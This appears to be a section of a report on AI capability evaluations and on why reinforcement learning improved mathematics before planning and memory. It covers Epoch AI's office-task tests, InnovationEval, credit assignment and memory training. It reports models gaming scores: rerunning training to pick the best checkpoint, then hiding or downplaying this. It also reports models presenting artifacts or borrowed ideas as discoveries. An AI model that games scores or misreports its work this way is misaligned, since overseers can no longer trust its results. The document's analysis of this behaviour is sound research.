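### Eleven tasks from one office

To test models on more of a job than research proposals, Epoch AI gave them work that its own staff do: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching AI data centers and designing research projects. In the October 2026 round, six models each attempted 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new hire would have. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

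Epoch AI judged the results against a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65 percent of the requirements. Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The requirements that the models met may have been the easy ones, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean that two thirds of the work is done.

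In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs ended before the model had given an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

Setting the limit too low was a minor error, of the kind researchers run pilots partly to catch. Astra's second mistake was worse. It failed to identify its own experiment as a possible cause of the problem, even though it had set the limit itself and had results showing that answers were missing, not wrong. This was a failure of scientific judgment and also of planning, because the sensible next step was to raise the limit and rerun the pilot.

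Fable 5.1's attempt at a graphic went wrong for another reason. The model had many examples of Epoch AI's style, but it made a cluttered chart with too much information. A designer at Epoch AI made a clean, simple one from the same assignment. The model had enough context, and a single chart needs little planning. It could presumably have described the style well, but it failed to detect that its own chart didn't match. Guo and colleagues found a similar gap between stating advice and following it in their game-playing agents.

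Models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI had removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, scores will stay low even as models take over more of the job. In February, Epoch AI's Anson Ho had tried a similar test on his own work, and the AI failed every task.

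In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports on a later round that included newer models. Those two and four others again failed to meet the standard for employees, although the two led Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. One small organisation set the standard, the people applying it were assessing possible replacements for themselves, and another employer might have accepted some of the work. But the known failures are more serious than departures from house style. Almost any employer would reject an experiment that reports a product of its own setup as a discovery.

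### Looking for an idea that people had already found

InnovationEval, also from Epoch AI, gave models a much larger assignment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether a model could invent a machine-learning technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which people had recently published. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper in training. Each had to beat a strong existing method, with 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access.

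This design involves both late results and judgment. The final score is a number, but an idea may need many hours of training before its value shows, and the model has to decide which ideas are worth that time.

Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Sol's achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time and excluded illegitimate gains, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

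The illegitimate gains came from repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Suppose a method has no effect, and its scores vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 1. One run will score 50 on average, but the best of ten will average about 51.5, which looks like progress. Both models knew that this inflated their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Both also reported methods that had little effect as if they were new and important.

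None of the four explanations covers this behaviour. The models had the relevant knowledge, and if their plan was to get a higher number, it worked. Because of this behaviour, a person has to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the research. A later section discusses how training may encourage it.

Owen and Bye could learn more than most evaluators about why the models failed, because they could supply the missing idea. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and showed signs of remembering its details. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. In a separate test, Fable 5 received the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the original result. A model can therefore have the right idea and still fail to make it work, so a lack of ideas explains only part of the failure.

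One of those attempts looks more like a planning failure than anything else in the study does. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, ran several experiments with bad results, and gave up. The published paper had shown that the technique works, so the fault was more likely in the implementation than in the idea. The model then tried a change of its own, which contributed little to its score. Sumner had told Claude to keep going during the attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody was there to tell Fable 5.1 the same.

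The study covers a single published technique, and another might have been easier or harder to find. It also tested the models on inventing something that took human researchers a long time, which is a high standard for any newcomer. Results on *TasteVal* suggest that Opus 5.5 might have spent the 3,000 hours better, since it gets more out of each experiment than experts do. But in InnovationEval the model also had to make the experiments work, which the coding agent does in *TasteVal*.

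## Why mathematics improved before planning and memory

A model that attempts a proof can find out within minutes whether it succeeded, while one that searches for a new training technique may need days of computing. A common explanation for why mathematics improved first starts from this difference in feedback. It has three premises:

1. Reinforcement learning improves the abilities that developers can score.
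2. Developers can score mathematics cheaply, quickly and as often as they like.
3. They can't do the same for a plan that takes months, or for a note that may prove useful much later.

If the premises are true, mathematics would improve first even if it were no easier than planning or remembering. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, explains METR's November results in much the same way. Reinforcement learning drove the gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

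### One score for every step

An agent's attempt may contain hundreds of steps, while the training software often gets a single score for the whole attempt. Researchers use the term credit assignment for the problem of working out which steps deserve the credit. The basic training method, the policy gradient, doesn't try to work it out. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, give its formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

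∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, J is its average score, τ is one complete attempt and R(τ) is the score of that attempt. At step t, given the history hₜ, the model writes aₜ with probability π_θ(aₜ | hₜ). The gradient ∇ log π_θ is the direction in which to change the weights to make that step more likely. E is the average over many attempts.

The formula multiplies every step by the same score. After a success, training makes everything in the attempt more likely, including steps that didn't help. A widely used variant, GRPO, first subtracts the average score of several attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as 0.75 and each failure as −0.25. GRPO then rescales these numbers. With enough attempts, the effects on steps that are equally common in successes and failures roughly cancel out.

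Long tasks need many more attempts for this to work. Suppose a task consists of n choices, each with a good and a bad option. The model picks at random, and the score is the number of good choices. A good first choice raises the average score by one point compared with a bad one, but the other choices make the score vary with a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/2, which is 1.5 points for ten choices and about 16 for 1,000. Training needs about 4(n − 1) attempts for the effect of the first choice to equal two standard errors. That is 36 attempts for ten choices and 3,996 for 1,000. Each attempt at the longer task also has 100 times as many steps, so the longer task takes about 4 million steps in total, compared with 360 for the shorter one.

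Real training is more complicated, and researchers disagree about how fast the noise grows. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives roughly linear growth for one part of the noise, under stated assumptions, while *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that growth can be exponential. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, warns that no rule based on length alone holds in general.

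Agent tasks can be much longer than mathematics problems. According to Zhang, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on competition mathematics, while agents in one software test averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent fails because of one bad command in turn 3, training penalises dozens of good steps along with it. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) reports that a method that does well on short mathematics and code tasks did badly on two kinds of long agent task. Its score on one peaked at 0.175 and then fell to 0.035, and its score on the other fell from 0.327 before training to zero. The paper's own method is designed to avoid this, so length doesn't make training impossible, but it makes the choice of method matter more.

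Mathematics also makes it easier to find the step that went wrong. Some of the methods that Zhang describes restart a solution from each line several times. If eight of ten continuations from line 5 reach the right answer, but only two of ten from line 6 do, then line 6 probably contains the mistake. An agent's environment is harder to restart because web pages change and commands have already taken effect. A decision that ended badly may also have been the best one available, given what the agent knew at the time.

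A final score also can't distinguish honest work from a trick that raises the number. If repeating a run and keeping the best result raises the score during training, the formula makes that habit more likely, along with everything else in the attempt. This may be how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol learned the habit they showed in InnovationEval. The trick is less effective in mathematics when Lean checks the proofs, because resubmitting a false proof doesn't make it pass.

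### What 30 billion tokens buy

The amount of compute each attempt takes matters as much as the noise in it. Suppose a training budget is 30 billion tokens and a model writes 100 tokens a second.

| | Proofs | Long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 30,000 | 30 million |
| Attempts within the budget | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Time per attempt | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| Most that pass-or-fail results can reveal | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

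A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. A pass-or-fail result gives a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of p, it gives

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is only 0.08 bits at a success rate of 1 percent. The thousand long attempts would then reveal about 81 bits in total. At a success rate of one in 1,000, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the thousand attempts succeeds, and training on pass-or-fail results would then learn nothing at all. A million attempts at the same success rate would produce about 1,000 successes.

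Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, made this argument with estimates for real models. Each token provides about 3 bits of information late in pretraining, but less than 0.0001 bits in reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, and perhaps a millionth of a bit in reinforcement learning on the longest software tasks that models could manage in 2025. At these rates, 30 billion tokens of pretraining would provide about 90 billion bits.

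Ord calls these upper limits. A model may not learn all the available information, and much of what is on the internet isn't worth learning. Developers can also get more than one bit of information from an attempt by giving partial credit, if they know how to score partial success.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply to arguments like Ord's, points out that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates to the weights, far too few for pretraining. It argues that nearly all the bits a model gets from pretraining help it predict words that have nothing to do with success at the task, while the few it gets from reinforcement learning are all about success. This would help explain why training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives it a signal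 on every token.

The reply weakens Ord's conclusion for skills that a model almost has, but not for other skills. A few well-targeted bits of information can make a model that solves a problem one time in five solve it nearly every time. But they can't teach a skill the model lacks entirely, and according to the essay, too, reinforcement learning works only on a base model that already succeeds some of the time. So the shortage of bits should limit progress most on long tasks where models still almost always fail.

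A larger budget for reinforcement learning would help, but the increase may have to be very large. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's published results that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning at the time of use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate is based on little data.

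Spending more money doesn't make a year-long trial finish sooner, however. A company could pay to operate a thousand shops at once, each run by an agent, but it would wait 12 months for the first thousand results and another 12 for the next thousand. By then it would have replaced the model several times. A simulated shop produces results much sooner, but the agent also learns any errors in how the simulation models customers.

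### What published texts leave out

A second explanation concerns the text models are trained on before reinforcement learning. Libraries and websites are full of finished proofs and established facts. They contain far less about how someone ran an eight-month project, including which supplier she nearly chose, why she later changed her mind, and what she had to remember from months earlier to do so. According to the reply to Ord, ordinary internet text has too few examples of agents at work for a model to learn such behaviour. Developers therefore add a stage of training, before reinforcement learning, on material that resembles the behaviour they want.

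Such material is expensive. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay, Patel argues that most recent progress has come from more and better data. Each skill, even polishing Word documents, takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples, explain their thinking and draw up grading rubrics. If developers want 1,000 examples of a skill, they need about half a year of one person's working time when each example takes an hour, but 83 years when each is a month-long project.

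But mathematical records are incomplete too, because published proofs leave out the dead ends, as Gowers complained. Models learned to search for proofs anyway. A checker identified their failed attempts, so they could make up for the missing records with millions of dead ends of their own. Missing data therefore can't by itself explain why mathematics improved first. It explains more in combination with slow feedback, because long projects have neither good records nor a quick way to generate them.

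Software is a useful test case because programmers publish version histories that show years of changes, often with reasons. If missing records are the main problem, models should handle long software projects better than equally long projects in fields where people discuss their reasons only in meetings, even when the results take just as long.

### A note that earned nothing

A third explanation is that models kept poor notes because they were never rewarded for keeping good ones. Developers mostly trained and tested models on isolated tasks, each beginning with an empty context window and ending with a score.

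The agent that repaired the shop's discount might succeed 80 percent of the time, whether or not it writes down that the discount starts at exactly 100 euros. On a later job that depends on that fact, it might succeed 90 percent of the time with the note and 50 percent without. If training scores each job separately and deletes the files in between, attempts with a note score no better, so training does not encourage notes, and it discourages them if it penalises length. If the files are kept and a single score requires both jobs to succeed, the agent earns that score 72 percent of the time with the note and 40 percent without.

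*Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) acknowledges that, under its own method for training memory, upkeep may help later tasks without getting credit. *Memory-R2* (2026) observes that only later performance shows whether an agent recorded the right things, so it trains over several sessions. Such work is recent. Luo and colleagues compared three earlier environments for training agents on long tasks and found none in which a task continued after the agent had lost its context.

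Linking the sessions provides the missing reward but makes credit assignment harder. When a note from session 1 helps in session 6, the credit is spread across the note and everything the agent did in between. *Mem-T* (2026) names sparse rewards and credit assignment as the main limits on training agents to manage memory.

### Training agents to manage their own memory

Developers began to reward memory anyway, in research systems in 2025 and in products in 2026. *Memory Type Varies* (2026) describes two of the early systems. MemAgent learned to work through histories of a million tokens, and Mem-α learned to maintain several kinds of memory at once. In the literature it reviews, trained memory control consistently beat fixed rules. However, one of the tests behind that conclusion is LoCoMo, where nearly all questions need evidence from only one or two sessions.

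Compaction has received the most attention, and *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) notes that model developers now address it in training. In a March 2026 post, Cursor described how its coding model Composer practises summarising its own history during reinforcement learning. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, this training halved compaction errors compared with a carefully engineered prompt, and used a fifth of the tokens. In one test, an early version of Composer 2 took 170 turns to get the game Doom to compile for an unusual processor, and several times cut more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000 along the way.

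Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) show in *CompactionRL* how much a coding agent depends on summaries of its history. When they changed only the model that wrote the summaries, the share of software repairs the agent completed ranged from 49.0 to 55.5 percent. They then trained models to write code and summaries together, with the final test result as the only reward. Two models gained between 4.9 and 6.7 percentage points on two coding benchmarks. Some of this gain must come from practice at coding, because the comparison is with the same models before training. The method was used to train GLM-5.2, a large open model. *AutoCompact* (2026) also trains the model to decide when to compact its history, using one pass-or-fail result.

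Rewarding a summary by the final result brings back the problem of credit, since a good summary may come before a bad decision. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, therefore added a more direct signal. After each compaction, the training software compares the probabilities that the model gives to its next actions in two situations, once with the summary and once with the full history. The summary's extra reward is

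−Σ KL( with summary ‖ with full history )

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another, and the sum runs over the tokens of the actions that follow. A summary that changes nothing about the agent's behaviour gets the maximum, zero. If it omits a fact that the agent would have used, the probabilities diverge and the reward falls, even if the attempt succeeds by luck.

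With a small model, this signal added 4.6 points on a web research test and 4.3 on software repairs, compared with training on the final result alone. The web test has only 150 questions, so the gain there is about seven questions. The results are still good evidence for the feedback explanation, because Jiang and colleagues improved the feedback without running extra attempts.

Luo and colleagues came closest to testing the isolated-task explanation. They gave a model with 4 billion parameters a folder that lasted for a whole task, while its context window was repeatedly cleared or replaced, and rewarded it only for succeeding at the task.

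| Task | What the agent has to carry forward | Success before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping in six linked sessions | The customer's wishes and earlier purchases | 11.6% | 97.1% |
| Software repair | Diagnosis, changes and test results | 10.9% | 26.6% |
| Research in a collection of documents | Evidence found so far | 36.7% | 55.5% |
| Machine-learning research | Hypotheses and results | 10.2% | 38.3% |
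| Average | | 17.4% | 54.4% |

The agent also voluntarily stored something in its files, found it again and used it in 20.9 percent of attempts near the end of training, up from 8.0 percent early on. Success rates rose partly because the agent got better at the tasks themselves, and all the shopping tasks drew on the same 720 products, which makes the 97.1 percent result less impressive. On a separate set of software repairs, success rose from 7.6 to 15.8 percent.

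One comparison in the study supports the missing-data explanation instead. Another agent trained on the same tasks with six special memory tools in place of ordinary files. It tried those tools in 53 of 261,941 responses and averaged 25.3 percent. Before this training, the model already assigned much higher probabilities to file commands than to the special tools. A model that has read a great deal of code has seen many examples of people saving and searching files, so training with files could build on those examples.

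The agents in these experiments became better at keeping notes, but their weights stay fixed once training ends, so the fixed-weights argument still applies to them. None of them practised on work that lasts for months. In *CompactionRL* and *RECAP*, an attempt includes at most three compactions.

### Planning puzzles, judgment and week-long tasks

Formal planning improved along with general reasoning, which complicates the contrast between mathematics and planning. By early 2026, the best model in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues rivalled specialised planners. This is consistent with the feedback explanation, since a program can check a Blocksworld plan as easily as a proof. On this account, the important distinction is between quick, checkable work and slow or uncheckable work, and much of planning belongs with mathematics in the first group.

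That still leaves open how models learned to plan. Developers may have trained them on such puzzles, or skill at mathematics and code may have carried over. If skill carried over, premise 1 is too narrow, because reinforcement learning also improves skills that nobody scored. Ord instead expected deep gains in the trained subjects and little breadth. The strong results on disguised planning problems look like breadth, but we can't be sure without knowing what the models were trained on.

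Judgment is a harder case for the feedback explanation. No program can check whether an evaluation is well designed, yet METR's ratings of models at designing evaluations rose within a year, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). The experts' rubrics that Patel describes could explain how. A second model can grade an answer against a rubric, so developers get a score without an automatic proof of correctness. Premise 3 would then be a matter of cost and reliability, and judgment would improve later and less evenly than mathematics. The METR result is only a pair of ratings, though, so it is weak evidence so far.

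The rapid growth of METR's time horizon up to November 2026 is harder to reconcile with the argument about bits, because models should have been learning less per token from longer attempts throughout that period. The most likely explanation is that much of a long task consists of short ones. A model that learns to check its work in 20-minute exercises also makes fewer lasting mistakes in a week-long project. If so, the shortage of feedback would mainly hold back skills that short tasks never require, such as recording a fact for use next month or giving up income now for a better position months later.

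### Where the explanations disagree

Slow feedback, missing data and isolated tasks could all have delayed progress in planning and memory. Most of the evidence fits more than one of these explanations, but each implies a different remedy.

| Explanation | What should help, even if nothing else changes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Slow feedback | Millions of quick, scored attempts, without any human examples | Amber Eye learned Slay the Spire from 13.8 million games of its own |
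| Missing data | Records of real projects, without any reward | The trained agent took to familiar file commands and ignored special memory tools |
| Isolated tasks | The same reward, but for linked sessions in which early notes matter | Voluntary use of files rose from 8.0 to 20.9 percent of attempts |

None of this evidence is a clean test. Amber Eye is a specialised program, not a language model. The file study involved no training on project records, and its agents got more practice as well as linked sessions.

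A better test would be to train a model on a company's archive, with ten years of emails, budgets and meeting notes, including what the staff expected from each product launch and how it turned out. If missing data is the main obstacle, the model should plan the next launch noticeably better. If slow feedback is the main obstacle, the gain should be modest, because the archive covers perhaps 20 launches and doesn't show what would have happened if the staff had chosen differently. If isolated tasks are the main obstacle, the model may learn a lot about launches and still fail to write down in January what it will need in September.
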